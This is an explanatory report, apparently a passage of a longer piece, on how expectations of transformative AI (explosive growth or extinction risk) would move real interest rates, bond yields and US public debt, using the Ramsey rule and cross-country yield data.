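# What Transformative AI Growth Scenarios Imply for Interest Rates and Public Debt

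## Bond yields, growth scenarios and public debt: the basics

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that changes the economy or human life as much as the industrial revolution did. Its approach could affect interest rates and government budgets, because both depend on how fast people expect the economy to grow. Faster growth helps a government with large debts by raising incomes and therefore tax receipts, but it can also raise the interest rate the government pays on those debts. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the federal government owes investors about as much as the economy produces in a year.

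### Bonds and yields

A government bond is a loan to the government that investors can trade. The government pays the holder a fixed amount of interest (the coupon), usually twice a year, and repays the face value on a set date, the bond's maturity. Until then, the holder can sell the bond at the market price. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to maturity.

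Bond prices and yields move in opposite directions. An *Investor Bulletin* from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives an example. An investor pays $1,000 for a ten-year US Treasury bond with a 3% coupon. A year later, new bonds pay 4%. Nobody will pay $1,000 for $30 a year when the same money now buys $40 a year, so the price of the old bond falls to $925. At that price, a buyer earns 4% a year from the $30 annual payments and the $75 gain when the government repays the full $1,000. If new bonds had paid 2% instead, the old bond's price would have risen to $1,082.

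A change in yield affects a bond's price more when the loan is longer. A bond that pays $1,000 in ten years and nothing before costs about $744 at a yield of 3% and $676 at 4%, which is 9% less. If the payment is thirty years away, the same change in yield lowers the price from about $412 to $308, or by a quarter. Investors in long bonds can therefore gain or lose a lot depending on conditions decades ahead, which is why economists interested in a distant event like transformative AI look at long maturities. Most movements in yields are small, and traders measure them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

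Share prices are hard to interpret as evidence of beliefs about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) explains that a share price can move either because investors expect different profits or because they put a different value on money that arrives later. A safe bond pays the same amount whatever happens to profits, so its price reflects only the value investors put on later money. The risk-free rate is the return on an asset that is certain to pay what it promises, and Treasury bonds are the usual stand-in for such an asset.

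### Real yields and expected inflation

The coupon on an ordinary bond is a fixed number of dollars, and inflation reduces what those dollars will buy. Economists therefore distinguish the nominal yield, which is the return in dollars, from the real yield, which is adjusted for expected inflation. Theories about growth and interest rates concern the real yield. A nominal yield can rise just because investors expect higher inflation.

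The United States also sells bonds that pay a real yield directly. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* page, the principal of these bonds rises and falls with the consumer price index, and the interest is a fixed percentage of the adjusted principal. If consumer prices rise by 3%, the principal on $1,000 of TIPS with a 2% interest rate becomes $1,030, and a year's interest on it is $20.60. At maturity the holder receives the adjusted or original principal, whichever is larger.

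Suppose a ten-year nominal bond yields 4.3% and ten-year TIPS yield 2%. The two investments pay the same if inflation averages about 2.3%, and the TIPS do better if it runs higher. Economists call the gap between the two yields breakeven inflation and use it as a rough measure of the inflation that investors expect. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, warns in *TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation* that risk premiums may also affect the gap. Investors who fear an inflation surprise will accept a lower yield on TIPS for the insurance, and the gap then overstates the inflation they expect. The Treasury calculates both yields every business day from the market prices of its most recently auctioned bonds (*Interest Rate Statistics*).

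### What goes into a long yield

Growth is only one of the things that can move a long yield. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in *The Declining Convenience Yield and Quantitative Tightening* (2026), use a standard decomposition:

long yield = expected short-term rates + term premium − convenience yield

Expected short-term rates are the rates investors think the central bank will set over the life of the bond. Over many years they should settle around inflation plus the neutral rate, which is the real short-term rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. In standard theory, faster growth raises the neutral rate, because the Ramsey rule ties the real interest rate to people's impatience and the growth of their consumption. But nobody can observe the neutral rate, and estimates of it vary widely. Another St. Louis Fed article, *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate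 of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026), compares six for the last quarter of 2025. They range from a little under 1% to a little over 3%, with an average of 1.43%. The highest comes from TIPS yields. With the current level this uncertain, a small rise due to AI would be hard to detect.

The term premium is the extra yield investors ask for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones. Someone who buys a one-year bond ten times in a row gets the current rate each year, but if rates rise, the holder of a ten-year bond must keep the original rate or sell at a loss. The premium can change a lot without any news about growth. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve cut its short-term rate by half a percentage point. Long yields do not usually rise when a run of cuts begins, but the ten-year Treasury yield rose from 3.65% that month to 4.79% in mid-January 2025. Over the same months,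 an estimate of the ten-year premium by Federal Reserve economists rose from 0.05% to more than 0.8%, which is about two thirds of the increase in the yield (FRED Blog, *The term premium*). Neither the premium nor the expected path of short-term rates can be observed in the market, and different methods of estimating them can give different answers (Bank of Canada, 2026).

The convenience yield is the part of the return that investors give up because Treasuries are safe, easy to sell and useful as collateral. The St. Louis Fed economists measure it by comparing a Treasury bond with an interest rate swap, a contract in which one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever the overnight rate turns out to be. The swap is nearly the same bet on future rates but has none of the Treasury's special uses. Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, Treasuries yielded less than the matching swaps.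 By the end of 2025, ten-year Treasuries yielded about 40 basis points more, so the convenience yield had turned negative. The economists attribute this to central banks selling off their bond holdings, and they suspect that worry about government debt also contributes. The evidence on debt worries is looser, but the timing supports the first explanation fairly well, because the British, German and Japanese convenience yields each fell after the country's own central bank began to cut back its holdings or purchases.

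### Deficits and debt

A government runs a deficit in any year it spends more than it collects. It borrows the difference, so past deficits add up to its debt. The usual measure is debt held by the public, which includes what the government owes to investors, banks and foreign governments but not what one part of the government owes another. In the United States, it was $30.2 trillion at the end of September 2025, according to *Deficits, Debt, and Interest*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a Washington think tank.

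The total deficit includes interest on past borrowing, while the primary balance is revenue minus all spending except interest. *By the Numbers* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, projects a total deficit of $1,853 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, made up of $1,039 billion in net interest and a primary deficit of $814 billion. More than half of the year's borrowing therefore goes to pay interest. Congress can change the primary deficit by changing taxes or programmes. The interest bill depends on the size of the debt and the yields investors demand. Changes in yields affect it slowly, because the government pays the old rate on each bond until that bond matures.

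A large economy can manage more debt than a small one, so economists divide government debt by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, to get the debt ratio. CBO (2026) puts the US ratio at 101% this year and projects that it will reach 120% in 2036 if tax and spending laws stay as they are.

Growth lowers this ratio by raising GDP, the denominator. Take a government with a debt of 100, a GDP of 100 and a primary balance of zero. At an interest rate of 4%, its debt is 104 a year later. If GDP grows by 5%, to 105, the ratio falls to 99% although the government has repaid nothing. If GDP grows by 3%, the ratio rises to 101%. The change in this example depends on the average interest rate on the debt minus the growth rate, which economists write as r minus g. This difference also helps determine a government's fiscal capacity, which is how much it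 can spend or borrow without default, unplanned inflation or unsustainable debt.

### What counts as transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky (2016) introduced the usual definition of transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving. He had in mind AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and he left open how it would do so. AI that did the work of scientists unaided could qualify, and so could AI that did most paid jobs at about the cost of a human worker. The term is broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can, because a system that was superhuman in a handful of sciences and useless elsewhere might still transform the economy.

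Economists have since defined transformative AI more strictly or more loosely to suit their models. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, keep Karnofsky's idea and split it into two cases that a bond market could price: "aligned" AI, which pushes world growth above 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, require machines that beat humans at every economically valuable task. Andrews and Farboodi require only a large and lasting effect on living standards, whether through consumption or through a risk to human survival. The choice of definition affects how to read the evidence. For example, an investor who expects AI to double the growth rate for a generation, but thinks 30% growth is absurd, believes in transformative AI by Andrews and Farboodi's definition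 but not by Chow and colleagues'.

### Four growth paths

The four scenarios below lie between AI having no effect and AI causing extinction or abundance. Actual growth could easily fall between any two of them. The figures assume that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| Path | Growth per year | Years for the economy to double | Size after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
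| Investment bust | 2%, after a temporary boom | 35 | about 122 |
| Modest gains | 2.1% to 3% | 33 to 23 | 123 to 134 |
| Fast growth | 5% to 11% | 14 to 7 | 163 to 284 |
| Explosive growth | 30% or more | under 3 | about 1,380 or more |

In the investment bust, companies borrow heavily to build data centres, the revenue fails to arrive, and growth drops back to its old rate while the companies still owe the loans. Modest gains mean 0.1 to 1 percentage point of extra growth a year. Compared with no extra growth, the economy after ten years is only 1% larger at the low end of that range but 10% larger at the high end, which makes a real difference to a government's finances. Basil Halperin, one of the three economists behind the paper on asset pricing, considers a boom like the dot-com years plausible. In a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative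 AI* (2026), he described a large surge in growth that does not reach 30% a year, and recalled that US growth rose to about 4% in the late 1990s.

Fast growth begins at about 5%, a rate Halperin said "would be astounding" for the United States. The top of the range, 11%, comes from a model by the economist Maresca in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2%. The economics blog Marginal Revolution published the paper's abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). A few poor countries have managed growth this fast for a while by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, but no country at the technological frontier has sustained it.

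The 30% benchmark for explosive growth goes back to Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether it could grow ten times faster. The estimates he used include earlier tenfold increases, with world growth first passing 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. His mechanism is a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who had more ideas, until birth rates fell in the late nineteenth century and broke the link. If AI systems could do research, their ideas would raise output, the extra output would fund more AI systems, and the loop would start again.

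In a shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson gave explosive growth a probability of at least 10% this century. He gave at least 25% to a slowdown in which, by 2100, the world economy doubles only every fifty years or so. A few tasks that resist automation could limit growth even if all the others are automated. The economists in the survey he consulted expected output per person to grow by about 2% a year, though they were not asked about advanced AI. Chow and colleagues, who use his 30% threshold, call it a rough approximation. Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines do all the work, output can grow as fast as the stock of computing hardware, historically 20% to 30% a year. Their model assumes that energy and other inputs keep up. The 30% figure is best read as an order of magnitude, so any conclusion that holds at 30%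 but fails at 15% deserves suspicion.

### Three questions

The standard view is that real interest rates will rise if people come to expect one of these paths, because people who expect to be much richer, or who fear they will not be alive, have less reason to save, and rates rise as saving falls. But uncertainty about the future can make people save more, and in Maresca's model the risk-free rate falls almost to zero even as growth reaches 11%.

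If the standard answer is right and expecting transformative AI raises real interest rates, today's long-term real yields reflect a forecast of AI's effects by people with money at stake. If that answer is wrong, a low yield could mean that investors doubt transformative AI is coming, or that they expect it and are saving to protect themselves from its effects.

Faster growth lowers the ratio of public debt to GDP and higher interest rates raise it, so the effect of AI on public finances depends on whether growth or interest rates rise more, and which rises first. It also depends on who earns the new income. Governments collect much of their revenue from wages, so if AI lowers the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers), tax receipts could grow much more slowly than GDP.

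## Why expected growth or extinction risk should raise real interest rates

The standard argument starts with one household deciding how much of this year's income to spend and how much to lend. If the real interest rate is r, each dollar it lends now buys 1 + r dollars of spending next year. The household should lend another dollar if that extra spending is worth more to it than the dollar it gives up today, and lend less, or borrow, if it is worth less. At the household's best plan the two are worth the same, and this condition gives an equation for the interest rate.

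### The Ramsey rule

Two things make a dollar next year worth less than a dollar now. People are impatient, and economists write the yearly rate of impatience as ρ (rho). People also get less out of an extra dollar when they spend more, so a dollar next year is worth less to those who expect their spending to rise. Take a household that spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year, a rise of 30%. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. A dollar next year is then worth 50/65, or 77%, of a dollar now, and impatience of 1% a year lowers that to about 76%. This household will lend a dollar now only if it gets back at least $1.31 next year.

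For some people the worth of an extra dollar falls faster than that, and for others more slowly. Economists capture the difference with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily people shift consumption between dates when the interest rate changes. If σ is 1, doubling a household's spending halves the worth of an extra dollar, as in the example. If σ is 0.5, doubling its spending cuts the worth of an extra dollar to a quarter, and the household is much keener to even out its spending over time. With C₀ for spending this year and C₁ for spending next year, the condition for the best plan is:

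1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (C₁ / C₀)^(1/σ)

Taking logarithms gives the Ramsey rule, which carries the name of the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The short form is exact if r, ρ and g are continuously compounded, and a good approximation if they are small yearly rates.

A household can borrow as much as it likes at the going rate, but all households cannot do so at once. If everyone expects to be 30% richer next year and tries to borrow against that future income, nobody is left to lend, and the economy produces no more this year than it would have anyway. The interest rate has to rise until households are content to consume what is available. The formula for one household's consumption plan therefore also gives the market rate.

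Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 1% then gives a real interest rate of 2%, growth of 5% gives 6%, and explosive growth of 30% gives 31%. The answer depends heavily on σ:

| Growth of consumption per person | Real rate if σ = 2 | Real rate if σ = 1 | Real rate if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% |
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 11% | 6.5% | 12% | 23% |
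| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

By their account, economists usually set σ somewhere between 0.2 and 2. At 0.2, even ordinary growth of 2% would mean a real rate of 11%, which no rich country pays. The rule also tends to predict rates that are too high. With σ at 0.5 and growth of 2%, it gives 5%, but the thirty-year real yield was 2.75% in late March 2026, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center interview. So the rule is a better guide to how far rates would move than to where they should stand today. Even the lowest figure in the bottom row, 16%, is more than three times any real yield in the American, British, Australian and Canadian data that Chow and colleagues collected, which never went above 5%.

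### When the rate should rise

A long yield is roughly the average of the expected one-year rates over the bond's life, so it should rise well before growth does. Suppose everyone knows that growth will be 2% for ten years and 30% after that. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the one-year rate will be 3% for a decade and then 31%. Today's ten-year yield is 3%, but the thirty-year yield is about 22%, because twenty of its thirty years fall in the boom. Long yields would therefore jump a decade before faster growth appeared in the statistics. The argument holds whether growth picks up gradually or overnight, as long as people become much richer before the bond matures.

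Over a year or two, however, high real interest rates often go with low growth. When a central bank pushes real rates above their neutral level, households and companies cut their spending and the economy slows. This effect fades once prices and wages have adjusted, so Chow and colleagues base their argument on bond yields at maturities of ten years or more.

### Risky growth

So far the household has known exactly how rich it will be. Suppose instead that a household spending $50,000 this year has an even chance of spending $30,000 or $90,000 next year. If it were certain of the $60,000 average, it would want about 21% interest to lend. But with σ at 1, an extra dollar is worth three times as much to it in the bad case as in the good one, so the bad case weighs more in its decision. It behaves as though it will have $45,000 for certain, and would lend even at an interest rate of −9%, because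 the loan is insurance against a bad year.

When the growth of consumption follows a bell curve in logarithms, the Ramsey rule gains a third term:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. The variance term hardly matters in a calm economy, where a standard deviation of 2 percentage points lowers the rate by 0.02 points if σ is 1. A standard deviation of 20 points lowers it by 2 points if σ is 1, or by 8 points if σ is 0.5, because the formula squares σ. Year-to-year uncertainty would have to be very large to cancel the effect of explosive growth. With σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 points to the rate, and it would take a standard deviation of about 75 points to remove them.

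Lasting uncertainty about future growth has a much stronger effect on long yields. Suppose investors think growth over the next thirty years is equally likely to be 2% or 30% a year. Average growth is 16%, which gives a rate of 17% under the simple rule. The actual thirty-year yield would be only about 5.3%, compared with 3% if everyone were sure of 2% growth. If growth is 30%, people will be so rich after thirty years that an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from the possibility of 2% growth. The bond is therefore worth about half what it would be if 2% growth were certain, which adds about 2.3 percentage points to its annual yield.

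### Extinction as extra impatience

Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that everybody dies. A household that lends a dollar has only a 99% chance of being there to spend the repayment, and it marks down the future by that amount, on top of its ordinary impatience. If δ (delta) is the yearly risk, the rule becomes:

r = ρ + δ + g/σ

A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real interest rate, whatever the value of σ. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave a more extreme example in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone who expects the same income next year, but thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct by then, should be happy to borrow $10 today if they owe less than $20 next year. That person would stop wanting to borrow at an interest rate of 100%.

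*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses the same ingredients to study how long a society should keep using an AI that brings both fast growth and a risk of extinction. Jones writes the chance of surviving T years as e^(−δT), which has the same form as the discount for impatience. He assumes 10% growth and tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, figures he describes as made up for illustration. With a 1% risk and σ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With σ at 0.5, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At a 2% risk, it should not start at all.

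Jones does not calculate interest rates, but his assumptions give them directly. With ρ at 1%, growth of 10% and a 1% extinction risk imply a real rate of 12% if σ is 1 and 22% if σ is 0.5. Growth accounts for most of both rates. When σ is low, extra consumption soon loses most of its value, so people are unwilling to risk their lives for it and see little point in saving for a future in which they will have plenty anyway. Andrews and Farboodi credit Jones with observing that beliefs about transformative AI should change investors' choices.

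Because growth and extinction risk enter the rule as a sum, we cannot tell from a yield alone how much each contributes. A real yield four points above normal could reflect four points of extra growth (if σ is 1), a 4% yearly risk of extinction, or two points of each. In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues showed that the split makes little difference. They assumed a yearly chance of transformative AI of 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052, with 30% growth if the AI is aligned and extinction if it is not. The thirty-year real rate came out at 5.8% if the AI was certain to be aligned and 6.3% if it was certain to be fatal.

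The two figures are close because a dollar paid in the distant future is worth almost nothing in either case. After twenty years of 30% growth, people are 190 times richer, so with σ at 1 a dollar is worth 1/190 of what it is worth today. After extinction it is worth nothing. The bond's price therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that neither has happened, which under these assumptions is about 37% after thirty years. A thirty-year bond at 37% of its normal price yields about three and a half percentage points more than the model's 2.8% rate without AI. An observer could tell from such a yield that investors expected a drastic change, but not whether they expected rapid growth or extinction.

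### Disasters that people survive

Extinction risk raises interest rates, but the risk of a lesser catastrophe can lower them. Andrews and Farboodi note that economists have long studied rare disasters, such as wars and depressions, in which consumption collapses but safe assets keep paying. A government bond is then worth most when people are poorest, so they accept a lower yield to own it. If there is a 1% chance each year that everyone's consumption falls by 40%, the risk-free rate falls by about 0.7 points with σ at 1 and by about 1.8 points with σ at 0.5. The same chance of extinction raises it by one point.

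The result depends on the bond still paying after the disaster. If the disaster brings down the government or leaves it paying in worthless money, Treasuries are poor insurance, and investors will want a higher yield for the risk of default. Predictions about AI catastrophe often don't specify whether bonds would still pay. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, machine learning researchers gave a median 10% chance that human-level AI leads to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Expecting extinction would raise real rates today, whereas expecting people to survive, poor and without influence but still collecting on their bonds, would lower them.

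### Share prices as a signal

Faster growth raises both companies' profits and the rate at which investors discount them. In the simplest model, a share that pays a dividend D, growing at rate g forever, is worth D/(r − g). If dividends grow as fast as consumption, r − g equals ρ + g(1/σ − 1) under the Ramsey rule. If σ is 1, the growth terms cancel, so with ρ = 1% shares are worth 100 times dividends whether the economy grows by 2% or by 30%. If σ is 0.5, they are worth 33 times dividends at 2% growth and about three times at 30%. Faster growth raises the value of a share relative to its dividend only if σ is above 1.

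Extinction risk, by contrast, always lowers share prices, because it raises r without raising profits. Expected growth and extinction risk can therefore move share prices in opposite directions, even though both raise bond yields. A chipmaker's high share price might be evidence that investors expect AI to be profitable, but we can't infer from it how much they worry about extinction. Share prices also depend on which firms end up with the profits. Chow and colleagues remain cautious about share prices in the 2026 version of their paper. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, they find a large effect on interest rates but an ambiguous one on the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe bonds, partly because misaligned AI would destroy the value of companies.

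### Borrowing to build

The effects described so far come from households saving less, but interest rates also depend on how much companies want to borrow. A company builds a data centre if it expects the project to earn more than the loan costs. If AI can do work that used to need people, each server or automated factory earns more, so more projects are worth building and more companies compete for the same pool of savings. The interest rate rises until some companies drop their plans or households save more.

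The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) expects the five largest cloud-computing companies to spend over a trillion dollars on AI-related investment in 2025 and 2026. According to its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, this spending is exceeding their earnings, and some of them are issuing debt to cover the gap. Halperin mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion, to his knowledge the largest ever issued by a company with a good credit rating, and thought such borrowing was probably already raising interest rates.

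How much investment demand raises real interest rates, and for how long, depends on how savers respond. In the simplest growth models, households eventually supply any amount of savings at the Ramsey rate. If companies offer a higher rate, households save more, the capital stock grows, and the return on additional capital falls back to where it was, so the rate rises only temporarily. If households respond sluggishly to higher rates, as Halperin assumes in his more advanced version of the argument, the effect lasts.

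The capital stock also affects how quickly interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues take the path of consumption as given, for simplicity. In practice, people who expect rapid growth or extinction can consume more immediately by letting buildings and machines wear out without replacing them. Short-term rates would then rise slowly, as capital became scarcer and its return increased. Long-term yields would still rise early because they reflect the average of expected short-term rates, but they would rise less than in the examples above.

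*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes a disagreement at the Federal Reserve over whether AI will push rates up. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argued in a February 2026 speech that businesses would need more capital and that households might save less in expectation of higher wages. He said he had raised his estimate of the neutral rate modestly in 2025 because of higher productivity. Stephen Miran, as a Fed governor in 2025, and Kevin Warsh, the current chair, have instead said they expect AI to cut production costs and inflation, which would let the central bank hold rates lower for some time without overheating the economy.

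The disagreement is about whether AI raises spending or capacity first. Warsh and Miran are right if AI adds to what the economy can produce before anyone spends the proceeds. But companies are investing heavily in data centres years before the promised output arrives, and households that expect better pay can spend some of it in advance. While that lasts, demand runs ahead of supply and Barr's argument is stronger. BIS simulations support this ordering. The neutral rate rises whether AI gives productivity a limited boost or transforms the economy. In another scenario, automation takes income away from the workers who would have bought the products, and the rate rises at first but later falls below where it started.

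The economist Tyler Cowen has also predicted that real rates will rise for a considerable period. He argued that demand for capital spending would be extremely high in a true AI boom, and that the productivity of capital is a major influence on real rates. He contrasted this with the usual expectation that rates fall as societies get richer, because there is more wealth to lend and lending becomes safer.

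*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates what growth would justify the capital spending of the five largest US technology companies. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the result as high expected growth with large uncertainty. According to Windfall Trust, interest rates rise only moderately in the model because households save a lot as a precaution against that uncertainty. The variance term of the Ramsey rule captures this saving, which offsets part of the growth term. The model leaves out the possibility that AI goes badly.

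### Borrowing limits and short lives

The household in the Ramsey rule lives forever and can borrow freely, unlike any real household. Chow and colleagues summarize economists' findings on whether the result holds without these assumptions.

Suppose people can lose their jobs or fall ill, and can neither insure against it nor borrow. Everyone would like to hold some savings for emergencies, and the person who most wants to save sets the interest rate. In a benchmark case that the economist Iván Werning worked out, the rule becomes r = ρ + g/σ − γ, where γ is a positive number that reflects this person's own income risk. The rate is lower at every level of growth, but each extra point of growth still raises it by 1/σ points. If ρ is 1%, γ is two points and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 1% and growth of 30% gives 29%.

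This benchmark assumes that a household's own risks are unrelated to the state of the whole economy. If they are related, the formula is more complicated and the effect of growth can be larger or smaller, though higher future consumption still raises the rate if all else is equal. The result also depends on whether the people whose saving and borrowing set the rate share in the growth, which is one reason AI growth might not raise interest rates. Unequal gains can also raise rates, however. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that each household's share of AI labour will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. One-year interest rates before the arrival then rise to between 10% and 16%, against about 3% otherwise.

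Growth can raise the real rate even if many people, such as seventy-year-olds, have little reason to care how rich people will be in forty years. Economists study this case with overlapping-generations models, in which people work when young, live off their savings when old, and then die. In a simple version with σ equal to 1, the real rate is ρ plus g plus a constant that depends on population growth and capital's share of income. Growth again raises the rate one for one, but for a different reason. The young save a fixed share of today's wages, and those savings pay for the machines that tomorrow's workers will use. If tomorrow's workers are much more productive, capital will be scarce relative to their productivity, and its owners will earn a higher return.

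The argument also holds under two other changes to the model. In models with preferences that separate dislike of risk from the wish to smooth spending over time, the link between growth and the rate still depends on σ. And if households fail to see what is coming but professional investors do see it, bond prices will still reflect it. Growth would not raise the rate if it did not make an extra dollar less valuable, for instance because new goods kept giving people something to want, or because people cared only about how they compared with their neighbours. Extinction risk raises the rate in all of these models.

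### Doubts about the extinction premise

A household that expects to be rich has an obvious reason to spend more now, but it is less obvious that people who expect human extinction would borrow.

When Halperin explained the argument in the Mercatus Center interview, he made an exception for people with a bequest motive, who would keep saving for their children. This exception matters a good deal when one person is dying, since the heirs will still be alive to use the money, but much less for extinction, which kills the heirs as well. How people save when they learn that their own lives will be short is therefore only a rough guide to how they would save if they thought everyone's would be.

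Another objection is that sensible people should plan for the world to survive, because their savings and debts won't matter if it ends. Card players in a losing position get similar advice to "play to your outs", meaning to assume that the card they need will turn up. Anyone who borrowed to spend more before the world ended would still owe the money if it survived.

Debts do hurt only survivors, as the objection says, but the Ramsey household already takes this into account. Suppose a person has $4 million of wealth and future pay, faces an interest rate of zero, and plans to spend $100,000 a year for forty years. The person then learns that there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years. With σ at 1 and no impatience, the best plan is now to spend about $178,000 a year for the first five years and, if still alive, $89,000 a year after that. The person accepts having less later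 in exchange for spending more in the first five years. Planning just for the case where you survive would make sense only if spending in those years had no value to you. The same logic applies to people who would rather spend the money on preventing the disaster, since that is also spending now instead of later.

A more serious difficulty is that the gain is small. By the same calculation, the new plan is worth about as much to this person as a 3.7% rise in spending for life. Most people would not rearrange their finances for that based on a forecast they only half believe, and the gain is smaller still if they have to pay interest to bring the spending forward. Yet if everyone followed the plan, spending would rise by 78% for five years, which no economy could supply. The Ramsey rule gives the interest rate that would prevent this. If most households would not try to follow the plan anyway,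 the rate does not need to rise nearly as far.

Even if everyone feared extinction and nobody made new loans, government bonds would still have a price, because somebody has to own the existing debt until it matures. If holders would rather sell and spend, yields rise until enough of them prefer to keep their bonds. With a 50% chance of extinction within a year, a one-year bond would sell for about half its usual price.

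Professional traders have less incentive than usual to correct bond prices here. A trader who thinks the market is ignoring extinction risk can bet that bond prices will fall, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. Chow and colleagues raised the possibility in their 2023 post that traders would therefore leave prices uncorrected, but thought this required a very sudden catastrophe and considerable scepticism about markets. A trader who expects explosive growth has a milder version of the same problem, since the profit may arrive when everyone is rich and extra money matters less. Without such traders, yields would rise only when many ordinary savers decided to spend more. The argument from growth is therefore stronger than the argument from extinction, which requires people to act on a danger even though they gain little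 by preparing for it.

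## What past data show about growth, mortality and real interest rates

Under the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate rises one for one with growth if σ is 1. CBO's workbook also implies a one-for-one link between real rates and productivity growth in the long run, according to *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026). Economists have looked for this link in the bond yields of recent decades and in records that go back centuries, and have reached different conclusions.

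### Real yields and later growth

The simplest test compares the real yield on inflation-linked bonds with later economic growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) did this in *AGI and the EMH*, the forum post that preceded their paper, using data for the United States from 1999, the United Kingdom from 1985, Australia from 1995 and Canada from 1991. They plotted the ten-year real yield at the end of each year against average GDP growth over the following ten years. For the United States and the United Kingdom, they also had data at 15 and 20 years. At all three horizons, growth tended to be faster after high yields than after low ones.

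On the fitted line, the American yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implies growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the British yield of −0.2% implies 0.7%. A yield one point higher was therefore associated with about one point more growth.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The data stop in 2022, so the American ten-year points cover only the fourteen decades starting in 1999 through 2012, and most of these overlap heavily. The 20-year chart has only four American points. Growth in the four countries also rose and fell together. Much of the pattern could come from a single change, if both yields and growth were lower after the financial crisis than before it. Slower productivity growth is also only one of the usual explanations that Christensen and Rudebusch list for the long fall in the neutral rate before 2020. The others are ageing populations, cheaper capital goods and a flood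 of savings from emerging economies. All of these happened over the same decades, and a chart of four countries cannot separate their effects.

### Real yields and expected growth

Investors set yields according to the growth they expect, which may differ from the growth that follows. In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues therefore used the ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation that the firm Consensus Economics collects from professional forecasters in 89 countries. For 14 countries, they measured the real rate using yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a much larger group, they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds. They then estimated how much higher the real rate was for each extra percentage point of expected growth.

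| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change from one survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

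Every coefficient is positive and none is above one. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates based on changes more than those based on levels, and the twelve based on changes average 0.53. At that average, an extra percentage point of growth adds about half a point to the real rate. This corresponds to a σ of about 1.9, near the top of the range economists normally use. The three highest estimates have standard errors of 0.21 to 0.26, so they are consistent with a one-for-one link.

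The average may be too low because forecasters' answers are an imperfect measure of what investors believe, and such noise pulls a coefficient towards zero. The correction for default risk could also lower it. Chow and colleagues estimated the chance of default from the price of credit default swaps, which insure bondholders against default, and subtracted that chance from the yield. If the insurance costs 0.4% a year and bondholders recover 60% of their money after a default, the implied chance of default is about 1% a year. Subtracting the full 1% overstates the cost of default, since the expected loss is only 0.4%. The error is largest in countries with risky debt. If those countries also have fast expected growth, the error makes the link between growth and interest rates look weaker than it is. The results stayed positive and significant when Chow and colleagues subtracted the insurance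 cost instead.

Even so, changes in expected growth account for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates.

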